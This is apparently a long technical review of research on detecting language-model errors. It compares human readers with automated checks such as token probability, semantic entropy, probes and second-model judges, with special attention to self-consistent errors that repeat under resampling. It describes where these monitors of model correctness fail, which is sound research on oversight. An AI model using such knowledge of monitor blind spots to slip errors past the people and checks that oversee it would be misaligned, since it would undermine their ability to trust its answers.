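As with GPT-5-mini and the lay raters, two different wrong answers reveal that there is an error. The joint errors in the table therefore overstate how many would go unnoticed if someone compared the answers. But disagreement doesn't show who is wrong. Only the physician listed the correct diagnosis in about 10% of cases, and only the strongest model did in about 25%, so someone who always sided with the physician would lose more correct diagnoses than they gained.

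### The same doctors before and after reading the model's answer

A later experiment recorded both kinds of judgment from the same people. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians working in dermatology answer 16 multiple-choice questions each. After answering alone, the physicians saw the answer from CORA, a system that uses Meta's Llama-4 Scout to answer from guidelines and a textbook, citing passages from them. They rated whether each cited passage supported CORA's answer and could then change their own.

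The published counts give CORA's record by subtraction. It was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions.

| | Before reading | After reading |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA wrong | 44 of 92 | 61 of 92 |
| Physician wrong, CORA right | 171 of 644 | 67 of 644 |
| Physician accuracy | 70.8% | 82.6% |
| Error correlation (derived) | 0.15 | 0.49 |

Working alone, the physicians correctly answered 48 of the 92 questions CORA got wrong (52%) and 73% of those it got right. After reading its answers, they correctly answered only 31 of the 92. Independent answers would therefore have underestimated the overlap in errors for the same physicians using the system. The overlap rose from 0.15 to 0.49, close to the rise in the DeepMind study, where raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict also over-relied on it.

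The change still helped on average, because physicians dropped many more of their own errors than they adopted from CORA. In the terms of the first section, they moved their threshold and accepted more of CORA's answers, both right and wrong.

Citations may be a large part of why physicians gave up correct answers. Physicians who were right when CORA was wrong gave up their answer in 15 of the 23 cases where they thought a cited passage supported CORA, and in 2 of the 25 where they didn't. However, Chanda and colleagues didn't vary the citations at random, so the errors that seemed well supported may have been more plausible anyway. The comparison also covers only 48 decisions.

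The experiment also shows how well a doctor's independent answer would work as an error detector. If a clinic flagged every question on which the physician and CORA disagreed, it would catch at least 48 of the 92 errors, and more if the two sometimes chose different wrong options. But it would also flag 171 correct answers, so at least 65% of the flags would be false alarms. Under the bell-curve model, this gives an AUC of at least 0.68, compared with 0.59 or 0.60 for lay readers who judged chatbot answers. The physicians had relevant training, so the difference can't be attributed to answering first.

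Other studies find that people and models influence each other. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), physicians made a diagnosis before seeing an AI agent's suggestions. After seeing them, the physicians corrected 35% to 47% of their initial errors, depending on the physician, but sometimes replaced correct diagnoses with the agent's wrong ones.

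Models can also copy people's answers. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) cites a randomised trial in which a model answered either before a clinician or after seeing the clinician's diagnoses. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's answer included every diagnosis on the clinician's list 48% of the time when it answered second, and 3% of the time when it answered first.

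### Predicting the results of neuroscience studies

Neither medical study recorded an automated confidence signal, but *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) did, using a test called BrainBench. Each item pairs an original abstract from the *Journal of Neuroscience* with a version that has the same background and methods but a different result, such as an increase where the study found a decrease. The task is to pick the original.

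The models didn't write an answer. The team computed how probable each model found the two texts, using a measure called perplexity. For a text of N tokens to which the model gives probabilities p₁ to p_N,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ)

Perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the token probabilities. If the geometric mean is 0.125 for one version and 0.120 for the other, the perplexities are 8.00 and 8.33. The version with the lower perplexity counts as the model's choice, and the gap between the perplexities, here 0.33, is the model's confidence.

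On 200 items that neuroscientists wrote, the models were right 81.4% of the time on average, compared with 63.4% for 171 human experts. Experts whose self-rated knowledge of an item's topic was in the top fifth were right 66.2% of the time. A check for memorised abstracts found no sign that the models had seen the answers in training. Both people and models were right more often when they were more confident.

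Luo and colleagues then tested whether the same items were hard for experts and models. They measured an item's difficulty for experts by the share who got it right, and for models by the perplexity of the altered version minus that of the original. The rank correlation in difficulty averaged 0.15 between a model and the experts, compared with 0.75 between two models.

The contrast is probably real but somewhat exaggerated. Chance affects a score based on a few experts, but not a model's perplexities, which are the same every time. With five answers per item and true difficulty varying by about 20 percentage points, this noise would shrink a correlation by about a quarter, so a measured correlation of 0.15 could mean a true one of 0.20. An expert who guessed would also be right half the time, since each item had only two options.

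Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, used these data to combine experts with models. They took 100 other BrainBench items, which GPT-4 had written under human supervision, with 503 expert answers. Their method is a logistic regression, which is much quicker to run than the Bayesian combination model for noisy images:

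probability that the first version is the original = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β₀ + β_H x_H + β_M x_M)))

Here x_H is the expert's confidence, positive if the expert chose the first version and negative if they chose the second. The model's perplexity gap, signed the same way, is x_M. The regression learns the weights β from the other items, so a judge whose confidence predicts accuracy well has more influence.

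For example, if β₀ is 0, β_H is 0.01 and β_M is 5, an expert who picks the first version with a confidence of 80 out of 100 adds 0.8. If the model picks the second version by a gap of 0.33, that subtracts 1.65, and the first version gets a probability of only 30%. If the gap is 0.1, that subtracts 0.5, and the probability rises to 57%, so the combined prediction matches the expert's choice.

Adding an expert improved all seven teams that could be made from three Llama 2 chat models. A team of one expert and one model also did better than a team of two models, which agrees with the result from the clinical cases. The experts here were slightly less accurate than the models they joined. The significance tests overstate the evidence because they treat the teams as separate observations, although all the teams used the same 100 items and the same expert answers.

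Without confidence in the regression, the gain was no longer reliable. Kerrigan and colleagues pointed out that a weighted vote between two judges can't beat the better one, so this result is almost inevitable for one expert and one model. The experts' confidence ratings were useful mainly at the top of the scale. Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2024) reported in the preprint that answers were right 63.2% of the time when confidence was low, 66.5% when it was moderate, and 81.9% when it was high.

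### Whether people get the model's confident errors right

The neuroscience result is only limited evidence that experts would catch errors that a model's probabilities miss. In the regression example above, even a fully confident expert adds only 1.0, so the expert can't overturn the model if its perplexity gap is more than 0.2. The gain therefore comes mostly from items on which the model was unsure, and a confidence threshold would have flagged many of those anyway.

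A direct test would measure how often experts were right on the items that a model got wrong with a large perplexity gap. Yáñez and colleagues don't report this number, but the answers and perplexities for each item are public, so anyone could calculate it. Guessing would score 50%. A result near 50% would mean that experts knew nothing useful about these items, and a result clearly below it would suggest that people and models share a false expectation, as on Koriat's misleading questions.

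However, there would be few confident errors to study. If a model got 10% of its most confident third wrong, the 100 items would include about three such errors, with around 17 expert answers in total. The 200 items written by neuroscientists might add six or seven errors. Including more models wouldn't help much, because the same items are hard for different models. With so few errors, the data could reveal a very strong pattern but not a moderate one.

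There are more clinical cases, but the models gave ranked lists without probabilities, so researchers can't tell which errors were confident. Researchers can request the data only to verify the published results. They could still run new models on openly available cases and record token probabilities or repeated samples alongside physicians' answers.

Amoei and colleagues propose that hospitals run a similar comparison on their own patients before adopting a model. A clinician and the model would judge the same cases separately, and the hospital would count the cases that both got wrong. As far as the researchers know, nobody has yet published such counts from a hospital or clinic that uses a model. They also show that the comparison would need many cases. In their example, clinicians err on 9.5% of cases and the model on 7.5%, and the hospital wants to rule out shared errors at more than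 1.2 times the rate expected by chance. A clinician and model with truly independent errors would pass this test only 3% of the time with 1,000 cases and 60% of the time with 20,000. A study of confident errors would need even more cases, because they are only a fraction of all errors.

### How much people add to stronger models

Yáñez and colleagues chose weaker models because people can add little to a model that is far better than they are. Neither their experiment nor the clinical one appears to have a 2026 replication with stronger models, but the combined d-prime formula suggests what one would find. On a task with one true and one false option, the share of correct answers equals the AUC. If an expert is right 63.4% of the time, a model is right 81.4% of the time, and their scores are unrelated, the best combination reaches about 83%. If the model is right 95% of the time, the combination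 reaches 95.4%. The expert then adds less than half a percentage point, compared with just under two for the weaker model, even though the expert's and model's errors are no more alike.

The dermatology experiment fits this pattern. CORA was right in 87.5% of decisions and the physicians alone in 70.8%. If someone had always known which answer to trust, the physicians' independent answers would have added 6.5 points to CORA's accuracy. The same calculation gives a gain of 10 points for the strongest model on the clinical vignettes and about 20 for the weakest. The comparison is rough, since one task was multiple choice and the other open-ended. After reading CORA's answers, physicians were no more accurate than CORA alone.

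Llama-4 Scout wasn't the best model available. With the same retrieval system, GPT-5 scored 93.0% on a larger set of dermatology questions, so corrections could raise its score by at most seven points. It scored 80.5% on open-ended questions from case reports published after its training, so it still makes many errors on new and unusual cases. No physicians answered those questions.

On some tasks, people can add almost nothing to what a model gets right. *RareLens* (2026) tested a model for rare diseases on a series of steps in a patient's care. The model got every step right in 21.3% of cases, physicians with its help in 10.0%, and physicians alone in 0.8%. If all three faced comparable cases, unaided physicians got every step right where the model failed in at most 0.8% of cases.

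People may also miss a larger share of the errors that remain, although a smaller contribution doesn't show this by itself. In the vignettes, physicians listed the correct diagnosis for 38% of the weakest model's failures but only 30% of the strongest model's. The error correlation was about 0.3 for both models, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that the stronger model's reasoning is closer to a doctor's. A better model gets more of the easy cases right, so its remaining errors are concentrated on cases that are also hard for people.

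## Wrong answers a model repeats every time

The clinical and neuroscience studies did not settle whether people catch a model's confident errors. Researchers who study automated checks have looked closely at one group of these errors, the wrong answers that a model repeats every time it gets the same question. Sampling consistency and semantic entropy both treat repetition as evidence of correctness, so they accept such answers. None of the studies in this section recorded how readers judged the same errors, so they don't show whether people miss them too.

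### Sixteen answers with one meaning

Tan and colleagues, whose semantic entropy result appears in the first section, call these self-consistent errors. In their test, the model gives its main answer to a question with randomness off, then answers the same question 15 more times with randomness on. Software compares the answers' meanings by checking whether they imply one another. A wrong main answer counts as a self-consistent error if all 15 samples mean the same thing as it does, and as an inconsistent error if even one differs.

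Whether an error counts as self-consistent depends on how much randomness the samples contain, which is controlled by the temperature. Tan and colleagues set it to 0.5. This in effect squares each token's probability and rescales the results to add up to 1, making likely answers more likely. Suppose a model gives a wrong one-word answer a probability of 0.8 and a different word 0.2. The wrong word's chance in each sample rises to 0.64/0.68, or 0.94, and the chance of getting it 15 times in a row is 40%. At a temperature of 1, that chance would be under 4%. The token probabilities for some self-consistent errors therefore still reflect a little doubt.

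Tan and colleagues counted both kinds of error in nine models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, ranging from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than small ones, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. These self-consistent errors may be on different questions, because a larger model may learn some facts that a smaller one got wrong and also repeat one wrong answer to questions where the smaller model's answers varied. The team doesn't trace individual questions across model sizes, so we can't tell how often this happens.

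Either way, self-consistent errors become a larger share of the remaining errors as models improve, which makes sampling less useful. For the Llama model in the first section, semantic entropy had an AUC of 0.92 on inconsistent errors and 0.52 on self-consistent ones. If self-consistent errors rose from 20% to 60% of the total and nothing else changed, the overall AUC would fall from 0.84 to 0.68.

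### Four families of detector

Tan and colleagues then tested four families of detector on four models and two question sets, one on science and one on trivia. They used equal numbers of self-consistent and inconsistent errors so that probes had the same amount of training data for each. The table shows their published AUCs, averaged over the eight combinations of model and question set.

| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors | Range for self-consistent errors |
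|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.46 to 0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.53 to 0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.36 to 0.54 |
| Probe, trained on the other question set | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.69 to 0.79 |
| Probe, trained on the same question set | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.75 to 0.86 |

Semantic entropy falls from near the top of the table to the bottom because a sampling check uses only the sampled answers. It must give fifteen repeats of a wrong answer the same score as fifteen repeats of a right one. If it works by plain counting, every self-consistent error gets an entropy of 0, the highest possible confidence. A correct answer can match that confidence but can't exceed it. Ties count as half in the AUC, so the AUC can't exceed 0.5. Two of the eight results are slightly above that, probably because this version of semantic entropy also weights the samples by their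 probabilities.

More samples don't help much either. They would expose errors that repeated 15 times by luck, but not those to which the model assigns nearly all its probability.

A probe uses the model's activations, which can differ even when two questions both produce 15 identical answers, for example because one is about a familiar subject and the other about an obscure one. A probe can learn such a difference if it exists and is related to correctness. It may not be, and the probes in the table do lose accuracy. Under the bell-curve model, a probe that accepts 80% of correct answers would miss about 15% of inconsistent errors and 35% of self-consistent ones.

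### Wrong answers to questions the model can answer

A model that repeats a wrong answer may still give the right one under a different prompt. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) looked for wrong answers that a model gives with high certainty even though it can answer the question correctly.

Each model answered every question six times, once with randomness off and five times with it on, after three solved examples. A question counted as known if all six answers exactly matched the answer key. Llama, Gemma and Mistral models with 7 to 9 billion parameters met this standard on about two thirds of the questions in a trivia set and a third of those in a set of real search queries.

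The team then asked the models the known questions again, with different text before each question. Some of this text was odd, such as a story about two students facing a hard test, but some resembled instructions a careful user might write. One Llama model correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but answered "Arctic fox" when the prompt began by asking for truthful and meticulously accurate responses. Under the most natural prompts, the models gave wrong answers to 4% to 11% of the questions they knew.

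The team measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap in probability between the two most probable first tokens, and semantic entropy. For each measure, the team chose the cut-off that best separated right answers from wrong ones in a sample with equal numbers of both. This is stricter than using the natural mix, in which right answers are far more common.

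Averaged over groups of natural prompts, 9% to 43% of the wrong answers to known questions were above the certainty cut-off, depending on the model, the questions and the measure. These high-certainty errors are uncommon overall. For the three models above, they occurred on at most about 5% of known questions.

Any imperfect score leaves some errors above its cut-off, so these percentages alone don't show that high-certainty errors are a special group. Comparing prompts gives better evidence. The team measured certainty by token probability and found that, when they changed the prompt, the sets of high-certainty errors on the search queries overlapped by 26% to 41%. Random sets of errors of the same size overlapped by only 5% to 14%. Some questions therefore seem to lead to confident errors under many different prompts.

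Methods that withhold uncertain answers worked well on errors in general but much worse on these. Prompts that told the model to reflect on its answer did worst. Performance dropped least for probes, and a probe trained with extra high-certainty errors did slightly better still. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, an earlier paper from the same group (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025), reported a similar range of 10% to 40% with other prompts. It also found that training a model to follow instructions makes the problem worse. The token probability was at least 0.5 for a fifth of the original Mistral model's errors, and at least 0.9 for a fifth of the instruction-trained version's errors.

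### Rewording the question

Since changing a prompt can make a right answer wrong, it can also make a wrong answer right, so checks that reword a question could catch errors that checks that only repeat it can't. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) put each question to two models in 30 wordings, with several instructions and five randomness settings. If any version produced the right answer, they called the error a semantic illusion. If none did and no answer expressed doubt, they called it a confabulation.

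Even for semantic illusions, a Gemma model answered the median question correctly on only 17% of the rewordings, and a Llama model on 13%. At those rates, three rewordings would all get wrong answers about 60% of the time, though the wrong answers might differ from one another, in which case a check could still flag the error. About ten rewordings were enough to sort most errors reliably. That takes little computing for a research project but a lot for a chatbot with millions of users.

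Kim and colleagues then tested 14 published methods for detecting or correcting errors. The detection methods gave their highest error scores to answers that expressed uncertainty, which readers can notice without software. A test set that counts "I don't know" as an error will therefore make a detector look more useful to readers than it is. The methods performed worst on confabulations, where signals from inside the model worked better than signals computed from its text. This agrees with Tan's results for probes.

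Two studies of exam questions show how many errors persist in more capable models when questions are repeated or reworded. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 questions from professional finance exams and financial reports. They changed each question in up to ten ways, such as reordering the options, translating it or adding irrelevant text, and made three variants for each type of change. Despite the paper's title, the models answered the questions themselves rather than judging other answers.

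The models were wrong in 2,014 of 23,170 cases. In 60% of those, the consistency score was at least 0.8, a common threshold for accepting an answer, and in 47% the models gave the same wrong answer in every variant. Accepting only consistent answers would lower the error rate from 8.7% to 5.8%. The share of errors with high consistency ranged from 48% on the easier of two levels of a financial analyst exam to 83% on calculations from company reports. The team tested only agreement, so the results don't cover probes or token probabilities.

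*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) used data from 53 student runs with 50 samples per question. On graduate-level science questions, there were 77% of cases in which OpenAI's GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time, and 48% of those repeated answers were wrong. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was this consistent in 62% of cases, and 36% of its repeated answers were wrong. The larger model was no more accurate overall, so its extra consistency was misleading. Part of that consistency came from a preference for certain option positions, which shuffling the options would reveal.

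### Missing definitions

Some repeated errors happen because the model wasn't given the information it needed. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, studied words that a document gives its own meaning. In one real contract, "Trademarks" means only the names listed in an exhibit. Another clause requires the distributor to report unauthorized use of the Trademarks, but doesn't indicate that the word has a narrow meaning. When asked whether the distributor must report a confusingly similar name that isn't on the list, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra answered correctly only if it was given the definition.

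This can easily happen because many systems search a long document and show the model only a few passages. In Wu and Xiao's tests on contracts, those passages included the relevant definition only 29% to 44% of the time.

For a more controlled test, they invented vocabularies for a trading desk and a restaurant group and wrote 761 multiple-choice questions about them. Without the definitions, DeepSeek V4 Flash got 229 wrong. For 93 of these (41%), it gave the same wrong answer in all ten further samples, even at a temperature of 1. Taking the majority answer corrected only 38% of the errors. On a subset of the questions, the model was wrong 44% of the time about common words with a new meaning, compared with 25% for invented words, which at least look unfamiliar, and 15% for words in their usual sense.

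Neither agreement among samples (AUC 0.56) nor stated confidence (0.46) was much use on the redefined words. Another model, Jev, which reports a confidence score with each answer, had an AUC of 0.64 on the synthetic questions without definitions and 0.82 when it saw a short explanation based on the source. Wu and Xiao didn't try a probe. A probe could probably detect little here beyond a general sign that the word might have another meaning, because the model may be entirely right about what the word usually means.

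The missing information has to come from outside the model. DeepSeek's accuracy rose from 70% to 97% when it had the source definitions. When it instead wrote its own explanation of each term first, it corrected 86 errors but made 79 new ones.

A language model drafted the answer keys. When two other models checked the keys for 20 synthetic questions, both supported only 18. A wrong key would show up as a very stable error. The 97% accuracy with definitions suggests that the synthetic set has few wrong keys. The contract questions may have more, since only 13 of 20 keys passed and the definition fixed only about half of the errors.

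### Associations that usually hold

Training data can also push a model towards a particular wrong answer. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, tested this with 20,000 invented people, each with a birth city, a university, an employer and three other attributes. A person's surname determined an attribute with probability ρ, and otherwise the researchers picked the attribute at random. They trained small language models on half of the people and kept the rest for testing.

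With no link, some detectors could tell the models' false answers from true ones quite well. As ρ rose towards 0.9, all of them got much worse, including token-based measures, a score based on the model's attention and a linear probe on its activations. Training the models to answer "I don't know" about unfamiliar people also worked less well when the link was strong, and larger models of up to a billion parameters did no better.

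At a ρ of 0.9, a guess from the surname is right about nine times in ten, so high confidence in it is justified. The guess is wrong for the exceptions, but nothing in the name identifies them, so the model's confidence is high for them too. For a simplified type of learning algorithm, Wang and colleagues prove that any version that generalises well to new cases must rely on such links. A version that only memorised its training examples would make errors easy to detect, because it would give no confident answers about new people, but it would be useless for new cases.

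To look for the same effect in real models, they took questions from SimpleQA and measured how often the people and places in each question appear in the same Wikipedia articles as those in the model's answer. Models, including GPT-5, were more confident and consistent when this overlap was greater. In two open models, the same detectors, including probes, became steadily less accurate as the overlap grew, and most did barely better than guessing where it was greatest. This evidence is less direct, because names that often appear together may differ from other names in other ways, such as how famous they are. This is also the only case in this section where probes did almost as badly as the other detectors.

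### Asking a second model

A second model should help with a repeated error if it doesn't make the same one. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently repeated only 9.6% of the self-consistent errors made by the smaller Qwen2.5 14B. They used this in what they call a cross-model probe. The second model reads the question and the first model's answer, and a probe on its activations predicts whether the answer is correct. The final score is a weighted average of this prediction and that of a probe on the first model:

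score = (1 − λ) × first model's probe + λ × second model's probe

The team chose λ on separate validation questions. On self-consistent errors, the average AUC rose from 0.81 to 0.86 when the training and test questions came from the same set, and from 0.75 to 0.83 when they didn't. Under the bell-curve model, the rise from 0.81 to 0.86 means that a probe that accepts 80% of correct answers would miss about 24% of these errors instead of 35%.

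Part of the gain came from a better judge. For answers by Qwen2.5 7B to science questions, the model's own probe had an AUC of 0.825. With the much larger Qwen2.5 72B as the second model, the best λ was 1, so the first model's activations added nothing. But small second models also helped, although they were slightly worse judges on their own. Llama 3.2 3B raised the AUC to 0.845 and Qwen2.5 3B raised it to 0.836. With these figures, the combined d-prime formula gives a correlation of roughly 0.6 between the scores of the first model's probe and the Llama probe, and 0.75 for the Qwen probe. The model from another family was therefore somewhat more independent, but far from fully independent. In the experiment with noisy images, pairs of machines had similar correlations, while a person and a machine had a correlation of about 0.4.

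Cross-model probes need labelled answers for training. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) avoid this by running a second model once over the question and answer and measuring its perplexity on the answer's tokens, which is higher when the model assigns them lower probability. In their example, a Llama model confidently gives 1942 as the year the United States entered the Second World War, and a Qwen model assigns "1942" a low probability.

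On multiple-choice exam questions, this signal had an average AUC of 0.73, against 0.59 for the entropy of the first model's own token probabilities. For OLMo 7B, an open model, the own-entropy signal was no better than guessing (0.50), but the surprisal of OLMo's answers under Qwen2.5 7B reached 0.90. On some sets of trivia questions, the first model's own signals were better. For example, a Llama model's entropy had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for surprisal under Qwen. Having the second model write its own answer and comparing the two answers gave higher AUCs but took ten to a hundred times as much compute.

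*Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) compared two answers from each of five models of similar size with ten answers from a single model. The mixed samples did better on average on all ten tasks. The AUC rose by 0.15 on questions that require several facts, but only a little on mathematics problems and on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. On SimpleQA, the AUC for GPT-4o rose from 0.59 to 0.70.

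Hamidieh and colleagues also looked at the 5% of answers on which a model agreed with itself most. Among these, other models disagreed more with the wrong answers than with the right ones. Some systems save money by consulting a second model only when the first seems unsure, so they would skip these cases. The researchers acknowledge that their method can't help when all five models make the same mistake.

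### How independent models are of one another

Different models often seem to make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared 71 models on four-option multiple-choice exam questions in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked among the wrong options at random. More accurate models agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different companies.

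The 60% and the 9.6% that Tan and colleagues found measure different things, so they don't contradict each other. The 60% covers only questions that both models got wrong, with three wrong options to choose from. The 9.6% covers all of one model's self-consistent errors in free-text answers, including those where the larger second model was right.

Newer models share errors too. On Wu and Xiao's synthetic questions, DeepSeek V4 Flash also failed 78% of the questions GPT-6 Astra got wrong, compared with 29% if their errors had been independent. The error correlation is about 0.5. In the finance study, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 were both wrong on 282 of 4,264 items, where independent errors would have produced about 45. Zhang and colleagues report 3.5 times as many shared errors as expected, but they seem to have counted only the 159 highly consistent ones. Counting all 282 gives a ratio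 of about six and an error correlation of about 0.6. Many of the items are variants of the same questions, so they provide less evidence than 4,264 separate questions would.

Two models might still reach the same answer in different ways, so their activations could be more independent than their text outputs. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with 15 open models from five families, ranging from 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters. Each model judged the same true and false claims, once through its probability of answering "yes" and once through a probe on its activations. The probe in the table measures how far a claim's activations lie along the line from the average for false claims to the average for true ones. To make the comparison fair, the team adjusted the text outputs to accept as many claims as the probes did.

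| | Text outputs | Probes |
|---|---|---|
| False claims that both models accept | 13.3% | 9.1% |
| Expected from the miss rates if errors were independent | 9.3% | 5.4% |
| Added by correlation | 4.0% | 3.7% |
| Error correlation | 0.25 | 0.28 |

Nearly all of the improvement is in the second row. Probes missed fewer false claims than text outputs did, so two probes had fewer misses in common, but their errors were at least as correlated as those of the text outputs. A second type of probe gave a similar result, with a drop from 14.5% to 8.8%. The probes also had an advantage because they were trained on labelled claims and the text outputs weren't.

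Pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation between probes from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both probes accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the other type of probe, the share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. Improving accuracy usually helps more, as the formula from the first section shows. If two judges each miss 20% of false claims and their errors correlate at 0.36, 9.8% of false claims get past both. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%, while lowering each miss rate to 16% at the original correlation reduces it to 7.4%.

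Disagreement between two probes exposed only about 40% of the more accurate probe's errors. Gorbett and colleagues also tried to find shared errors without an answer key by giving the models a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them. But if two models both accept the false claim and reject the true one, each model's answers are consistent, so this check can't detect the error.

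A second model can still help detect repeated errors. Tan's cross-model probe and the two disagreement methods all improved on signals from a single model. But much of the benefit may come from the second model's accuracy, and a second model from any family is likely to share some of the first one's confident errors.

### The missing readers

None of these experiments showed the repeated wrong answers to people, and no published study seems to have measured how often readers catch self-consistent errors compared with inconsistent ones. The closest evidence is self-reported. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 68% of participants said they had come across false output from a language model, and 58% of those said they recognised it mainly by poor quality. One mentioned inconsistent answers. Users can't detect a self-consistent error that way, because the model gives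 the same wrong answer each time they ask. People can also report only the errors they noticed, so a survey like this can't measure how many they missed.

A sampling check that accepts only unanimous answers misses every self-consistent error, so the errors that both readers and the check miss are the self-consistent ones that readers accept. Suppose that 41% of a model's errors are self-consistent, as in Wu and Xiao's synthetic test, and that readers accept 78% of all wrong answers, a rough estimate from the lay-reader experiment. Combining these figures from different experiments, the Fréchet bounds imply that readers and the check would both miss between 19% and 41% of all errors. Readers would accept between 46% and 100% of the self-consistent errors, a range too wide to tell whether they catch these errors more or less often than others.

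The answer probably depends on where the error comes from. If a model can answer a question but gives a confident wrong answer under one prompt, the fact is often fairly well known, and a reader who knows it would reject "Arctic fox" at once. In the *HACK* study, among questions that two models could both answer, the sets they got wrong overlapped by only 9% to 16%, so these errors look more like quirks of one model than beliefs that people share.

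When a definition is missing, a reader who sees only the same clause has no more information than the model and will probably make the same mistake. Someone with the whole contract can look the term up, and a lawyer would know that the capital letter in "Trademarks" signals a definition. Errors from associations may be the hardest for both people and automated checks to catch. A reader who knows nothing about a person with a Russian surname may also guess that the person was born in Russia. These are guesses about readers that nobody has tested on the errors from these studies.

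In a fairly simple test, researchers could take 200 self-consistent and 200 inconsistent errors from one model, on the same subjects and in similar wording, mix them with correct answers and ask people which answers they accept. If readers accept around 78% of errors, a gap of about eight percentage points between the acceptance rates for the two kinds would be distinguishable from chance even with one reader per answer. With several readers per answer, researchers could also see whether the most convincing errors are the ones the model repeats every time.

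## Popular misconceptions in training text and in readers

People repeat some wrong answers so often in writing that a model trained on that text gives them high probability, and many readers already believe them. A popular misconception can therefore make the model confident in a wrong answer and lead readers to agree with it. This is the most direct reason to expect people and automated checks to miss the same errors.

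### From a common belief to a joint miss

In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) call such answers imitative falsehoods and wrote a test for them. One question is "What happens if you crack your knuckles a lot?" GPT-3, an early large model from OpenAI, answered that you may develop arthritis, which is false according to the answer key.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of the sentences on this subject in the training text name arthritis and 10% say that nothing happens. A model trained only to predict text does best if it gives the arthritis answer a probability of about 0.9, so the answer scores as confident on token probability. At a temperature of 0.5, the answer's chance in each sample rises to 0.99, and five samples all repeat it about 94% of the time. When they all agree, semantic entropy is 0. P(True) is not an independent check either, because it depends on the same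 training text. Someone who has heard the warning since childhood accepts the answer too. Koriat found a similar pattern in people. On items that most people get wrong, those who answer incorrectly tend to be more confident than those who answer correctly.

People write many things they don't believe, so a false claim can be common in training text without misleading many readers. When Lin and colleagues asked four GPT-3 models what happens if you smash a mirror, the second-largest model's answer was that it will shatter into a million pieces, while the largest model's was that you will have seven years of bad luck. The claim about bad luck is common in print, but few readers would take it as fact. Lin and colleagues suspect that false answers about health or law are more likely to deceive people than those about proverbs and myths.

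### What TruthfulQA measures

To build the test, Lin and colleagues wrote questions that they expected some people to get wrong because of a false belief. They put each question to GPT-3 several times with random sampling and dropped those it consistently got right, which left 437. They then wrote 380 more without trying them on the model. The 817 questions cover 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracy theories. The team chose more than half of them because GPT-3 got them wrong at least some of the time, so the scores don't show how often misconceptions come up in ordinary use.

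With the best of several prompts, GPT-3 avoided false statements on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for the human baseline. That baseline is one person, who answered 250 of the questions with internet access and a suggested limit of two minutes each. It shows how well a careful person can do with a search engine rather than how many people hold each belief, and the team didn't survey the public. The person also wrote answers instead of judging the model's, so the test gives no joint miss rate.

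Other results suggest that the model's errors came from imitation. Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones from the same family, as expected if they had learned the training text better. But the larger models did better on control questions, which the team made by changing one to three words to turn a misconception into ordinary trivia, so odd phrasing can't explain most of the errors. By contrast, GPT-3 probably gave 14,812 as the product of 1,241 and 123 (it is 152,643) because it had learned too little about multiplication, and larger models should make fewer errors of that kind.

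Paraphrasing the misconception questions barely changed the scores, so a check that rewords a question would probably expose few of these errors. It can still expose wrong answers that depend on one particular prompt.

Larger models no longer do worse on the test. *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* (Lin, Chua and Evans, 2025) reports that the most capable models now often score highest, and that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest model tested, was probably close to human level. Part of the improvement comes from later training that rewards truthful answers. Developers may also have trained their models on TruthfulQA or similar questions. If so, the models may still repeat less famous misconceptions more often than their scores suggest.

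### Probes and semantic entropy on misconceptions

Even if a model's output only reflects what people commonly write, its activations might still contain information about what is true. Cho, Wu and colleagues tested this in *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) by giving each model TruthfulQA questions with prewritten right or wrong answers and training a probe on the activations at the last token. Across 11 models with 124 million to 14 billion parameters, the probes' AUCs ranged from 0.80 to 0.97. Signals based on the models' output did much worse than the probes on the four models where the paper compares the two.

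| Signal | GPT-2 | GPT-2 Medium | Mistral 7B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| P(True) | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Probe | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.94 |

In the detailed analysis that gives the AUC of 0.58, semantic entropy averaged 0.06 for correct answers and 0.12 for wrong ones. Five samples that split four to one would have an entropy of 0.50, calculated from the counts alone, so the samples mostly agreed with each other for both correct and wrong answers.

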